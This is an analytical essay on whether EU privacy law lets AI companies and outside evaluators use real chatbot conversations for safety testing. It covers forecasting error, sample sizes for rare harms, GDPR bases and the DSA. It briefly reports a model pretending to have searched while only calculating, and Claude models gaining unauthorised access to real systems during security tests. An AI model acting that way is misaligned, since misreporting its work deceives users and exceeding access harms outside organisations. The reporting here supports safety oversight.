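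The forecasts of exact rates were less impressive. For GPT-5.4, they were no more accurate overall than assuming the model would behave like its predecessor. They were more accurate than that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and a company most needs to know about changes of that size. Across all the models, the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The worst forecast for GPT-5.4, which was 21 times too low, was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live product, and engineers may be able to fix those differences.

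All of this comes from OpenAI employees who studied OpenAI's models, and nobody outside the company can repeat the work with the same chats. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried the closest public substitute. WildChat is a collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose authors received free access to ChatGPT models in return for agreeing to publication. Williams and colleagues ran the same comparison, so the loss from using public data has a number:

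| Source of the conversations | Average error in the predicted rate |
|---|---|
| Recent private ChatGPT traffic | Factor of 1.75 |
| WildChat | Factor of 2.44 |

For ordinary conversation, this loss is smaller than one might expect, given that the chats are two or three years old. An outside evaluator could use WildChat to learn roughly which failures are common and which are rare. It is much less useful for comparing models, since it identified the better of two OpenAI models only 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It is weakest for agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools. In the six categories most closely related to such work, Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times larger than in the others. People who know their chats will be published may also avoid the subjects needed to study self-harm or delusion.

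### How many chats does a rare harm require?

Suppose a chatbot gives a certain harmful reply in one of every 100,000 chats. An evaluator needs about 300,000 random chats for a 95% chance of seeing the reply at least once, because the chance that *n* chats all lack it is 0.99999ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 300,000. As a rule of thumb, the number of chats needed for a 95% chance is three divided by the rate. Sheahan and Carroll apply the same rule when they write that 100,000 samples give a 95% chance of catching something that happens 0.003% of the time.

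One case proves that the harm occurs but says little about how often. About 100 cases are enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 20% either way:

| How often the harm occurs | Chats for a 95% chance of one case | Chats needed to expect 100 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 10 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 1 billion |

Harms this rare still matter because ChatGPT's users send billions of prompts a day. If one prompt in 100,000 led to a harmful reply, every billion prompts would produce 10,000 harmful replies.

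Testers can't easily generate 300,000 queries by hand. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 queries every three hours to respect the companies' limits, and at that pace 300,000 would take 250 days. Collecting enough chats from volunteers would also be hard. If each donated 100 chats, the evaluator would need 3,000 volunteers to expect three cases of the harm. Studying a particular group takes even more chats. If teenagers wrote 2% of all chats, the evaluator would need a random sample of 15 million to get 300,000 of theirs, and would also need to know the users' ages.

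A targeted search can reduce the number of chats that anyone has to examine closely. In one project, OpenAI had AI models search past conversations for signs that the user's mood had worsened. The conversations they flagged were about twice as likely to contain violations of the company's rules for its models. If the same ratio held for the harmful reply in the example, 150,000 such chats would be enough instead of 300,000. But software has to search a much larger collection to find them, so targeted searches reduce the amount people read more than the amount of personal data the company uses.

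Even a very large sample of chats is of little use for studying the rarest failures. A failure that occurs once in ten million chats has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a random million. OpenAI puts the limit of its own experiments at about one in 200,000 messages and still uses red-teaming for rarer dangers. For the rarest and most catastrophic failures, evaluators therefore depend mainly on tests that need no user data.

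### Harms, misuse and single incidents

Measuring harm to users is where real chats are hardest to replace. Williams and colleagues' figures for replies that broke OpenAI's rules on three sensitive subjects show why. They give the number per 100,000 replies:

| Subject | GPT-5.2, in use | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Mental health | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
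| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |

Violations involving emotional reliance more than doubled with the new model. The forecast did not predict this increase, even though it was based on real conversations. OpenAI learned of it only by measuring real traffic after the release. An outside evaluator would have missed it even with the best possible pre-release test.

These figures probably understate what evaluators need. The graders judged one reply at a time, but a delusion may grow over weeks without any single reply looking alarming. To study how it grows, an evaluator has to follow one person across many chats, which makes that person easier to identify. A chat log also doesn't record what the user did next. Linking chats to later behavior would require health records or interviews, which raise consent problems that medical researchers know well.

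Removing account identifiers would remove much of the evidence needed to find misuse. A fraudster may spread a project over several accounts and make each request look innocent, and an investigator who can't tell which chats belong together may see nothing wrong.

Some incidents involve no users. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the four cases. It later searched about 481 million, many of them from its own tests and training, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a scan had flagged. It found no other cases as serious. The company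 also assembled transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator.

Someone investigating a chatbot that encouraged a particular teenager to harm herself could not avoid personal data in this way. They would need her chats, and would need to know the chats were hers, to connect the chatbot's replies with what happened to her.

Evaluators can use what they learn from real failures to improve tests that contain no personal data. OpenAI reports that it turned failures observed in a long-running model into new tests, and that doing better on these tests led to safer behaviour in actual use. Someone has to see the original failures, but the evaluators who run the finished tests may never need to.

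### How much of this could privacy law touch?

Nobody appears to have counted safety evaluations by type, so any percentage would be a guess. Privacy law hardly affects two of the six categories in the first table: capability tests with red-teaming, and tests through the public interface. It could restrict the other four, although tests built from conversations can partly replace private chats with public ones.

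For outside evaluators today, privacy law would affect a smaller share of evaluations than this count suggests. Charnock and colleagues based their access levels partly on published reports of existing evaluations, and none of the levels requires user chats. Sheahan and Carroll write that outsiders generally cannot get real conversations. If the GDPR blocked every transfer of chat logs, most testing of dangerous capabilities before release could continue. The block would limit research on how products affect their users, but only the companies can do most of that research now.

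The GDPR could also restrict the companies' own studies of European users, even those in which the chats never leave the company, such as OpenAI's work with replayed conversations.

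## Does the GDPR allow users' chats to be used for safety testing?

The GDPR probably allows an AI company to test its chatbot on ordinary chats without asking each user for consent. Chats about health or sexuality are a harder case because Article 9 forbids their use unless a listed exception applies. Researchers need such chats to study self-harm in real use. None of the European regulators' main documents on AI deals directly with safety testing, so companies have to infer the answer from rules about research and model training.

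Suppose a company randomly samples 300,000 of its European users' chats to find out whether its model encourages self-harm. Software flags 2,000 of them, which the company sends to an outside evaluator for an independent judgement.

Most of the 2,000 chats will show a person in distress and a model that responded properly. Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2 in use and found 5.1 self-harm violations per 100,000 replies. If each chat contained five replies, the sample would hold about 75 violations. Someone has to tell the harmful replies from the acceptable ones, so the evaluator would read more than 1,900 intimate conversations in which the model did nothing wrong.

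### Legitimate interest, step by step

The company could ask users for consent, but according to the EDPB, a controller may not make consent to research a condition of using a service that does not need the research. Relying on voluntary consent would shrink the sample and might skew it, as it did among the heart patients in Michigan.

Legitimate interest avoids both problems. A company relying on it must meet three conditions, which the EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) restate for private companies that collect data from websites to train models. The company or a third party must have a legitimate interest, the use of personal data must be necessary for that interest, and the rights of the people concerned must not outweigh it.

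A legitimate interest is the easiest condition to satisfy. The EDPB gave developing a conversational assistant and detecting threats to an information system as examples of legitimate interests in Opinion 28/2024, which it adopted in December 2024 at the Irish regulator's request. Preventing a chatbot from encouraging suicide is at least as worthy an aim. The interest can also belong to a third party, so the company may count the safety of future users as well as its own interest in avoiding lawsuits.

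Necessity depends on whether the company could learn the same thing with less intrusion. The web-scraping guidelines suggest that developers consider synthetic data before they collect personal data, and a regulator could ask why synthetic conversations would not be enough. The company has a good answer, because models can often recognise scripted tests, and OpenAI's forecast for GPT-5.4 missed a large rise in emotional reliance that only real traffic revealed.

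The company would also have to justify the number of chats it uses. A sample of 300,000 suits a harm that occurs once in 100,000 chats. For a harm that occurs once in 1,000, the company would need another reason to use that many, such as needing to estimate the rate precisely.

If a regulator disagreed with the company, it would most likely be over how to balance users' privacy against the benefits of the test. People tell chatbots things that they have told nobody else, and a leak could lose them a job or end a marriage. In the company's favour, the test might save lives, software would do most of the reading, and the company would make no decisions about individual users. Under Article 6, controllers must take particular care when the person is a child. Teenagers' chats are therefore the hardest to justify using, even though teenagers are among the users whom a self-harm test most needs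 to protect.

Safeguards can tip the balance, but under the EDPB's draft research guidelines, which draw on Opinion 28/2024, measures that the GDPR already requires, such as a written assessment of the risks, don't count. The company would have to go further, for example by letting users opt out without giving a reason, leaving out temporary chats, or allowing staff to read flagged passages only on a system that blocks copying. If the remaining risk outweighed the benefit, the company would have to add more safeguards and repeat the assessment, or find another legal basis.

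With measures like these, the company has a strong case for running the software over ordinary chats. It has a weaker but still reasonable case for letting people read the 2,000 flagged chats, as long as it first removes names and account details.

### Purpose, notice and storage

The company collected the chats to answer its users' questions, so using them to study self-harm is a change of purpose. It could have avoided this by listing safety testing among its purposes from the start, since the EDPB accepts that a controller may collect data for several purposes at once. If it didn't list safety testing, it can rely on the presumption that research is compatible with the original purpose, but only if the test is scientific research.

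Without that presumption, Article 6(4) requires the company to compare the old purpose with the new one. It must consider how closely the two are linked, its relationship with its users, how sensitive the data are, the possible consequences for users, and its safeguards. Safety testing should be compatible with the old purpose for most chats, because people expect the maker of a product to check that it is safe. The sensitivity of the flagged chats, however, counts against the company.

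Giving notice in advance is easier than adding it later. Because the company collects the chats directly from its users, it must tell them about a new purpose before the test begins. Under Article 13, it must also name the recipients of the data or describe what kind of organisations they are. Replacing account numbers with codes would not remove this duty, as the Single Resolution Board case showed. A company whose privacy policy never mentions outside evaluators would therefore have created its own reason to refuse them access.

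Users may also object for reasons related to their own situation. The EDPB's draft lets a controller reject an objection to research if the work is necessary for a public-interest task under EU or national law, including when the controller's own interest coincides with that public interest. A company that cannot cite such a law would normally have to remove the person's chats. If many people with mental illness objected, the study would underestimate the harm to them.

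The EDPB expects a controller to decide before a study begins how long it will keep the data. The controller may keep chats for as long as others need them to check the results, for instance during peer review. It may also keep them for later projects if it can explain how it expects to use them and the projects fall in a defined area, such as the effects of chatbots on mental health, rather than "research" in general.

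Deleting too much would also weaken the study. If the company immediately destroyed the 298,000 unflagged chats, nobody could find out how many harmful replies its software had missed. It could instead keep a random sample of a few thousand until the evaluator had checked the software's accuracy.

### What users have learned from privacy policies

The balancing test also depends on what users can reasonably expect, and AI companies have a poor record of telling users what happens to their chats. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined the privacy policies of six American developers. All six appeared to train on users' chats by default, and some kept the chats indefinitely. The policies often lacked essential information about what the companies did with the data.

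A test of the kind described here sends the most intimate conversations to human readers at another organisation. Few users are likely to expect that from a sentence about improving the service, though those who know that a company trains on chats may not be surprised that it tests on them too. It also matters to people that training can leave traces of a conversation in the model, whereas a test leaves the model unchanged.

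OpenAI's replay study offers one partial solution, since everyone in its sample had at least been able to refuse. The EDPB suggests another, which is for the controller to ask organisations that represent the people concerned what those people would expect. For a self-harm study, the company might consult a suicide-prevention charity or a group of former patients and record their answers.

### Chats about health and sexuality

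Legitimate interest does not lift the prohibition in Article 9. Almost all of the 2,000 flagged chats would concern someone's mental health, and others in the sample would reveal a user's sexuality, religion or politics.

The company also cannot disregard sensitive chats because there are only a few of them. In 2023, in a dispute between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the Court of Justice held that when a company collects sensitive and other data together and cannot separate them, the prohibition covers the whole set, even if only one item is sensitive. A company testing whether a chatbot gives wrong tax advice could first use software to remove chats about illness, but in a self-harm test the same filter would remove the chats the test needs to examine.

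The company would have to find one of the exceptions in Article 9. These are the ones that come closest:

| Exception | Would it cover the self-harm sample? |
|---|---|
| Explicit consent | Only for users who agree, which could bias the results |
| Vital interests | Only to protect life when the person cannot consent; it suits an emergency, not a study of past chats |
| Data that the person has manifestly made public | No, because the chats were private |
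| Legal claims | Only for chats that a particular claim requires, such as those of a user whose family sues |
| Substantial public interest | Only if EU or national law provides for it |
| Scientific research | Only if the test is research and EU or national law provides for it |

Consent is more promising than it looks in the table. The EDPB's draft allows broad consent, so a company could ask users once whether they would contribute to research on chatbots and mental health. But the EDPB advises controllers not to rely on consent from people whose condition severely affects their capacity to give it, which may include users in a suicidal crisis. Asking users when they open an account would be safer than asking during the conversation that the evaluator wants to read.

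The exception for public data might help with collections such as WildChat, whose contributors agreed to publication. According to the EDPB, the exception applies only if the person intended, by a clear action, to make the sensitive information available to the general public. Someone who agrees to publish one conversation has not made public anything else they have told the company.

The remaining option is the exception for research under national law, which caused so much trouble for hospitals. Countries differ here too. Germany's Federal Data Protection Act, which the EDPB lists among the relevant laws, permits research on sensitive data without consent if the controller's interest substantially outweighs that of the people concerned. A company there could at least argue that its safety testing meets this condition.

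Ireland may matter more, because many of the largest technology companies have their European headquarters there. Ireland's Health Research Regulations define health research broadly enough to cover studies of how social and environmental factors affect health. A study of whether a chatbot makes depressed users worse could fall under that definition. A company could argue that its test examines the model's replies, not the user's health. If that argument failed, the company would face the same consent rule as Irish researchers who use old patient files.

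The problem that held up medical research therefore recurs in one part of AI evaluation, the study of self-harm, delusion and emotional dependence.

### The AI Act's exception for bias

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI systems, narrowly permits the deliberate use of sensitive data. In its original form, Article 10(5) allowed developers of high-risk AI systems to use such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Developers had to show that synthetic or anonymous data would not suffice, keep the sensitive data from other parties and delete them afterwards.

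The EU has since changed the AI Act through a separate AI Omnibus, which a minister signed for the Council on 8 July 2026, according to Matheson's *The AI Digital Omnibus* (2026). The proposal for that law moved the permission to a new Article 4a and extended it beyond high-risk systems. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* says Article 4a covers deliberate use of sensitive data to find and correct bias, whereas a proposed GDPR exception covers sensitive data that a developer never wanted.

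A company might use this permission to test whether its chatbot gives worse advice to gay users in distress than to others. The company could not use it to test whether the chatbot encourages self-harm in general, because a model that harmed every group equally would have no bias to correct. The original wording would not have helped the outside evaluator either, because it barred other parties from accessing the data.

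Legislators can therefore write an exception for one kind of AI testing when they want to. They have not written one for dangerous replies.

### Would the test count as scientific research?

Several of the company's difficulties would become smaller if its test were scientific research. The EDPB's draft guidelines give six factors for deciding. Work that meets all of them is presumed to be research, while a controller that misses some must explain why its work still qualifies. An in-house safety team and an independent institute would have different weak points:

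| Factor | In-house safety team | Independent institute |
|---|---|---|
| Systematic method | Met if the team writes a plan before it reads the chats | Met on the same condition |
| Ethical standards | Needs a credible review, which the company may have to arrange | Easier for a university with an ethics board than for a small evaluator |
| Verifiable and transparent results | Doubtful if the findings stay inside the company | Stronger if it publishes, but others may be unable to see the chats |
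| Autonomy and independence | Doubtful if managers choose the questions or can stop publication | Met if it chooses its questions and can publish freely |
| Aim of adding to general knowledge and wellbeing | Met if the lessons go beyond one product | Usually met |
| Potential to contribute something new | Good for a new method, poor for a routine check | The same |

The EDPB wants researchers to have the autonomy to define their questions, choose their methods and publish their results, whether they work for a university, a charity or a company. One of its examples is a drug company that hires qualified researchers to run a trial of its own product. The EDPB counts this as research because the team follows a plan reviewed by an ethics committee and publishes its results in a journal. A safety team that worked in the same way could also claim to be doing research.

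In another EDPB example, which is closer to AI evaluation, a fictional start-up called GSPM AI wants to study bias in generative models. It forms a joint group with a university, wins a grant that requires established methods, submits the project to the university's ethics board and publishes a peer-reviewed paper. The EDPB treats the project as scientific research even though the start-up may use the results commercially. A similar partnership would be the safest arrangement for the self-harm study.

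At the other end, the EDPB does not consider it research when a retailer analyses its customers' purchases to improve its marketing, because the retailer's own marketing experts do the work and it shares the results with nobody. Most of a company's routine safety monitoring takes a similar form, though for a better purpose. For example, a team that counts harmful replies every week and reports only to its managers produces no public knowledge.

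Any study that uses private chats is hard to verify. The EDPB wants others to be able to criticise a study's data as well as its conclusions, but accepts limits that protect trade secrets. OpenAI published the methods and error rates of its replay study, which is more than the retailer does, but outsiders cannot repeat the work on the same conversations. If an institute received the 2,000 flagged chats and judged them itself, the results would be easier to trust and the company would have a stronger claim to be doing research.

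This gives companies a legal reason to involve outsiders and publish. A company that keeps its safety findings secret can still rely on legitimate interest for ordinary chats, but it will struggle to use the research exception for chats about health. The EDPB also treats filtering and sorting data for a study as part of the research, so the scan of all 300,000 chats could have the same legal status as the study.

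### Processor, joint controller or separate controller?

The outside evaluator's duties depend on who decides how and why to use the 2,000 chats:

| Role | When it applies | What it means for the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Processor | The company sets the task and the evaluator follows its written instructions | It needs no legal basis of its own, but cannot use the chats for its own studies and must return or delete them |
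| Joint controller | The company and the evaluator design the study together | They must divide their duties in an agreement, and users can exercise their rights against either |
| Separate controller | The evaluator sets its own questions and decides what to do with the chats | It needs its own legal basis and its own exception under Article 9 |

Whether an organisation is a controller or a processor depends on what it does, even if this contradicts the contract. Under Article 28, a processor that starts to decide the purposes and means of processing for itself becomes a controller for that use. The EDPB tells organisations to work out and record their roles, particularly when several help write the research plan.

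Processor is legally the simplest role, and companies can arrange it with a standard kind of contract, but it is the least suitable role for an evaluator that wants to be independent. If the company asked only whether the model gave instructions for self-harm, a processor that noticed signs of emotional dependence would have to ask the company to widen the task before it could search the chats for more examples.

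A contract can restore some of this independence. Because the GDPR governs the evaluator's use of personal data and not its opinions about the results, the company could keep control of the chats but promise that the evaluator may publish overall figures and criticisms without approval. The evaluator would still not be free to choose its own questions under such a promise.

An evaluator that decides why and how the chats are used is a controller and has to repeat much of the company's analysis. A private institute could rely on legitimate interest, and the EDPB's draft would give its research significant weight. It could also use the exemption from notifying each person, since it got the chats from someone else and would probably have no way to contact the users. For the health data, it would again need national law or explicit consent. If the company were in Ireland and the institute in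 Germany, they might have to comply with both countries' rules, as the hospitals in ESCAPE-NET had to comply with the rules of six countries.

An evaluator that belongs to a public authority cannot rely on legitimate interest for its official tasks, so it needs a law that assigns it those tasks.

### When an American company already holds the chats

A European hospital had to send its records to the United States before an American researcher could read them there. An American AI company may already store its European users' chats on US servers, which makes data transfer a smaller obstacle but does not remove it.

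If users deal with an Irish subsidiary, the subsidiary already needs a lawful way to send chats to its American parent, such as the Data Privacy Framework or the standard clauses. If they deal directly with the American company, no other controller is transferring their messages to it, but the GDPR still applies to that company under Article 3 because it serves people in the EU. The EDPB considers it a transfer when the company passes the chats to another organisation outside the European Economic Area, even if both are in the same Californian city.

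What happens next depends on the evaluator:

- **An American business** can join the Data Privacy Framework or sign the standard clauses.
- **An American non-profit** usually cannot join the framework, because it falls outside the powers of the US regulator that enforces most of it. It can normally sign the clauses.
- **A US federal agency** faces the sovereign immunity problem that has troubled the NIH since before 2019.
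- **A British evaluator**, including UK AISI, benefits from an adequacy decision for the United Kingdom.

Unlike the NIH, most AI evaluators can sign a contract, though they may find the process slow and expensive. The company also has to name someone who will be responsible for the data if the evaluator loses them.

Keeping the chats on the company's own computers would not avoid these rules, because remote access from outside the European Economic Area also counts as a transfer. But it would make a leak less likely, which would strengthen the company's position in the balancing test.

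### What regulators have said and done

Opinion 28/2024 is the regulators' most general statement on AI models. In it, the EDPB accepts that a company can rely on legitimate interest to develop and deploy a model if it passes the three-step test. The relevant factors include whether users could expect the use, their relationship with the company and where the data came from. But the EDPB left out special-category data and the compatibility of purposes, which are two of the hardest questions in the self-harm study.

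Ireland's Data Protection Commission is the most important national regulator here because it leads the supervision of many of the largest technology companies. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (September 2026) reviews its supervision of AI products from 2021 to 2025. Alongside formal investigations, the regulator runs a voluntary process in which companies discuss a product before they start using personal data for it. It reports a significant increase in discussions about AI, partly because of generative models.

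A process of this kind could reduce the uncertainty that led hospitals to refuse lawful studies. A company could show the regulator its plan for the 300,000 chats and correct it before anyone read the chats. The review's advice on AI has headings for transparency, legal basis, the right to object, data minimisation, children and automated decisions, but not for safety tests. A company that wanted to share chats with an evaluator would therefore have to raise the subject itself.

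The same regulator has also intervened. On 4 December 2026 the Data Protection Commission's *statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools and AI model training* (2026) announced that several companies had abandoned plans to train models on private messages, such as emails, that they would have obtained when users connected an AI agent to their accounts. The regulator called such training a serious intrusion on users and non-users and said it did not comply with the GDPR. It also told companies not to train on special-category data unless they complied fully with the law, and several committed to this.

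As the regulator says, the statement is about training, not testing, so it is not evidence that the self-harm study would be unlawful. But one of its reasons also applies to testing. Someone who wrote to a friend did not agree to let the friend's AI agent read the message, and has the same complaint whether a company then uses the message to train a model or to test one. The company in the example would be wise to remove chats that contain other people's messages. If it also excluded every other agent session, it would lose evidence about agents, the systems that public chat collections represent worst.

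The United Kingdom's regulator published its own expectations of generative AI developers on 8 October 2026. Jameson's *Mind the gap* finds that they broadly match the EDPB's but differ on documentation and special-category data. A company running one self-harm study on British and European chats would have to check both sets.

### The proposed article on AI

The Digital Omnibus, which the Commission proposed in November 2025, could settle part of the argument about legitimate interest. It would add an article on AI to the GDPR, called Article 88bis in the governments' version. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, the article would confirm that legitimate interest can be a legal basis for using personal data to develop and operate AI systems and models. Safeguards and the right to object would apply to these uses whichever legal basis a company chose.

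Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that the governments explicitly opposed this article in their compromise text of 15 April 2026. By 21 October, they had adopted a version of it as their negotiating position. A company that planned its testing around either text would have taken a considerable risk.

Businesses have reasons to want the article. *Digital Regulation*, a commentary by the law firm Osborne Clarke, welcomed the Commission's original proposals because they would give more certainty where the present rules are hard to apply. Others doubted that they would. The lawyer Lokke Moerel, in an opinion piece mentioned by White, thought the Commission's proposals on AI training would create more problems than they solved.

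The strongest opposition comes from noyb, the campaign group of Max Schrems, the Austrian lawyer whose complaint about Facebook led to *Schrems II*. In noyb's *AI* (2026), Schrems describes the governments' text as a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. The group argues that the text would let companies use almost any personal data they hold, including old chats and information about people who were never their customers, as long as the use had some connection with AI. It also says the promised safeguards add nothing, because the articles the text refers to already apply to every controller.

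noyb is right that repeating existing duties protects nobody further. Its claim that companies would automatically win is less secure. Cornelißen points out that the balancing test belongs to legitimate interest and would therefore remain, and *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* also reports that Article 6 would still supply the legal basis. In September, noyb's *KI* (2026) had predicted that the balance would favour AI companies in nearly every case. That is a forecast about regulators and courts, and the recent conduct of the Irish regulator gives some reason to doubt it.

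The dispute is mainly about training. ETUCE's *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), a statement by the European federation of teachers' unions, objected to an earlier draft because companies might train on data about pupils and teachers. The article's wording would also help safety testing, though that was not the reason for it. A test that might prevent a suicide and an experiment that might sell more subscriptions would fall into the same category under the article, and any distinction between them would have to come from the balancing test.

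An outside evaluator might benefit less from this proposal than the company would. A company that tests its own chatbot is plausibly developing or operating an AI system. An institute that only reads 2,000 chats and writes a report does neither, so it might still have to rely on the ordinary rules. Another proposal, Article 25a, could help the institute more. Coded data would not count as personal data for a third party that could not identify the people in them. This would help only if the text of the chats did not itself identify the users. An evaluator working on the company's instructions would be a processor and would remain under the GDPR in every case, so the independent institute could end up with fewer duties.

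The proposed rule on sensitive data matters most for the self-harm study, but it would help very little. According to Cornelißen, the governments would tolerate such data only if it remained in training data incidentally, not if a company set out to collect it. A company that found such data would have to delete it or, if that were technically impossible, keep it out of the model's answers and away from third parties. The 2,000 flagged chats are sensitive data that the company deliberately looked for and wants to give to a third party, so it would still need explicit consent or a research law to use them.

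## What happens when another law orders access?

A company that shares chats voluntarily has to provide its own legal justification. When an EU or national law orders the sharing, that obligation can serve as the legal basis. The company then doesn't have to weigh its interests against its users', and users generally lose the right to object, which would remove one source of bias from the self-harm study.

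The GDPR's other conditions still apply. Chats about health need an exception under Article 9, the company may use only what the law requires, and a transfer abroad needs its own permission. Lawmakers and courts have combined orders of this kind with privacy rules in at least five settings that bear on AI evaluation:

| Source of the order | Who receives data | What they receive | Position in December 2026 |
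|---|---|---|---|
| EU drug safety rules | Medicines authorities | Coded reports of patients' serious reactions | Routine practice |
| AI Act | The European Commission | Information about tests and incidents, and access to models | The Commission has had enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| Digital Services Act | Researchers whom a regulator has approved | Data for studying a service's risks to society | Duties for ChatGPT start in January 2027 |
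| Digital Markets Act | Google's rivals in search | Anonymised search records | Sharing is due to start in January 2027, but Google has appealed |
| A US court | The New York Times and other plaintiffs | 20 million de-identified chats | OpenAI says it has complied |

### Reporting a drug's side effects

A doctor who learns of a serious adverse event in a European drug trial normally has 24 hours to tell the sponsor, the company or institution responsible for the trial. If the sponsor suspects that the drug unexpectedly killed a patient or put a life at risk, it has seven days to report this to a European database. The sponsor does not need the patient's consent to send the report, although it concerns her health. The report identifies her by a code because regulators don't need her name to understand what happened.

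*Digitizing the Informed Consent Process* (De Sutter, Meszaros and colleagues, 2022) explains that the EDPB distinguishes between two kinds of activity in a trial. Work that protects safety and the reliability of the results, such as archiving the trial's main file or showing data to inspectors, can rest on a legal obligation and, for sensitive data, on the public interest. Pure research cannot rest on a legal obligation, so it needs the patient's explicit consent, a task in the public interest or a legitimate interest.

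The distinction matters when a patient withdraws her consent. Researchers who relied on that consent must stop using her data and delete or anonymise them, unless another legal ground applies. The sponsor's reporting duty is such a ground, so the sponsor can keep evidence of a dangerous reaction after the patient leaves the trial.

An investigation of a single chatbot incident resembles drug safety reporting, because a particular person has come to harm and an authority wants to know whether the product contributed. The self-harm study of 300,000 chats looks more like research. Nobody has reported an injury, and the company is searching for harm it doesn't yet know about.

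However, the EDPB's distinction depends on what a law requires, and a law can also require a search. For example, EU law requires drug companies to keep checking the safety reports they hold for signs of new risks, which is similar to screening chats for harmful replies. Article 9 of the GDPR makes this easier with an exception for public health, which gives the quality and safety of medicines and medical devices as examples. A general-purpose chatbot is not a medicine and is usually not a medical device, so a company that wants to treat screening chats as a legal obligation has to look for that obligation in another law, most obviously the AI Act.

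### What the AI Act requires

Article 55 of the AI Act covers general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, meaning models powerful or widespread enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. They must also assess and reduce the risks from the models' use, and report serious incidents.

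This duty gives a company only a weak argument that it is legally obliged to study real chats. The argument is that the company can't meet the duty otherwise, since tests before release miss some harms. But under Recital 41 of the GDPR, a legal basis should be clear and precise, and people should be able to foresee how it will apply to them. A user who read Article 55 would not learn that the company had to examine her conversations. The duty is more useful as support for a claim of legitimate interest, because it shows that legislators consider safety evaluations important.

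The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, is more specific. After a model's release, signatories are to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to:

- the most capable version of the model on the market;
- the version with the fewest safeguards;
- the model's chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes out before it answers.

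The Code makes exceptions, for instance for a model about as safe as one the company has already assessed. Users' conversations are not on the list, nor were they in the three levels of access that Charnock and colleagues proposed.

The Code's terms on monitoring after release come closer to covering chat logs. They suggest methods such as collecting users' feedback, paying people who find faults, and logging and analysing the model's inputs and outputs, which make up a chat, in a way that preserves privacy. But a signatory can choose other methods, and it does the analysis itself. Self-harm is also not among the four risks that every signatory must assess, which are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A signatory must consider other risks too, including those to public health, but it has more room to decide that it doesn't need to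 study self-harm.

Of these rules, incident reporting most clearly applies to private chats. Under the Code, a company has 10 days to make an initial report if its model was involved in someone's death and 15 days if it was involved in serious harm to someone's health, including mental health. The company has to describe the chain of events and, as far as it can, the cause. After a suicide, it could hardly do so without reading the person's conversations. Such a report is the nearest equivalent to a drug company's report of a serious reaction, and legal obligation is a plausible legal basis for it under the GDPR. The report goes to the Commission's AI Office and sometimes to national authorities, but independent evaluators have no right to see it.

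Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can also demand a company's documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance. That wording is broad enough to cover users' chats, such as those connected with an incident, if the Commission can show that it needs them. The Act leaves the GDPR in force, and a separate, similar regulation binds the Commission when it handles personal data, so the Commission would have to explain why totals or anonymous extracts were not enough.

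Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. An outside evaluator could gain access this way even if the company objected. The article provides for access to the model through an API or other technical means, and to its source code, but it does not mention records of how people have used the model.

A company that refuses the Commission's requests risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million for withholding information, compared with up to €400 million for a serious violation of the GDPR. In medical research, the fear of fines discouraged only sharing, because a hospital that refused to share records usually risked nothing.

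### Researchers' access under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online services such as social networks and search engines, comes closest to giving outside evaluators a right to see private chats. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI must therefore meet the law's strictest duties from January 2027. According to a summary by the law firm Slaughter and May, it will have to assess risks every year, including risks to children and to users' mental well-being, and again before launching features likely to have a critical effect on those risks. It must also give data to vetted researchers.

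Under Article 40 of the DSA and the detailed rules that have applied since October 2025, a researcher gets access in five steps:

1. The researcher applies to a national regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator. The coordinator in the country where the company has its EU base takes the decision, which for OpenAI means Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán.
2. The regulator checks that the researcher belongs to a research organisation, is independent of commercial interests, discloses the project's funding, needs the data and can keep them secure. The researcher must also promise to publish the results free of charge.
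3. If the application passes, the regulator sends the company a reasoned request, which sets out the data, the deadline and the method of access. It has 80 working days from the application to decide whether to send one.
4. The company has 15 days to ask for changes. It must propose another way to provide the data or suitable alternatives.
5. The regulator decides on the company's objections within another 15 days.

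A company can ask for changes only if it does not have the data, or if access would seriously endanger the security of its service or confidential information such as trade secrets. Users' privacy is not a separate ground for asking, but the regulator considers it when examining the application and can require the researcher to work in a secure environment from which no raw data can leave.

This could remove the fear of making a legal mistake, which held back some hospitals. OpenAI would be following a regulator's request under EU law, so it could use legal obligation as its legal basis. For chats about health, it would still need an exception under Article 9 of the GDPR. The exceptions for research and substantial public interest require a basis in law, and OpenAI could argue that Article 40 of the DSA provides one, although a court may have to settle this.

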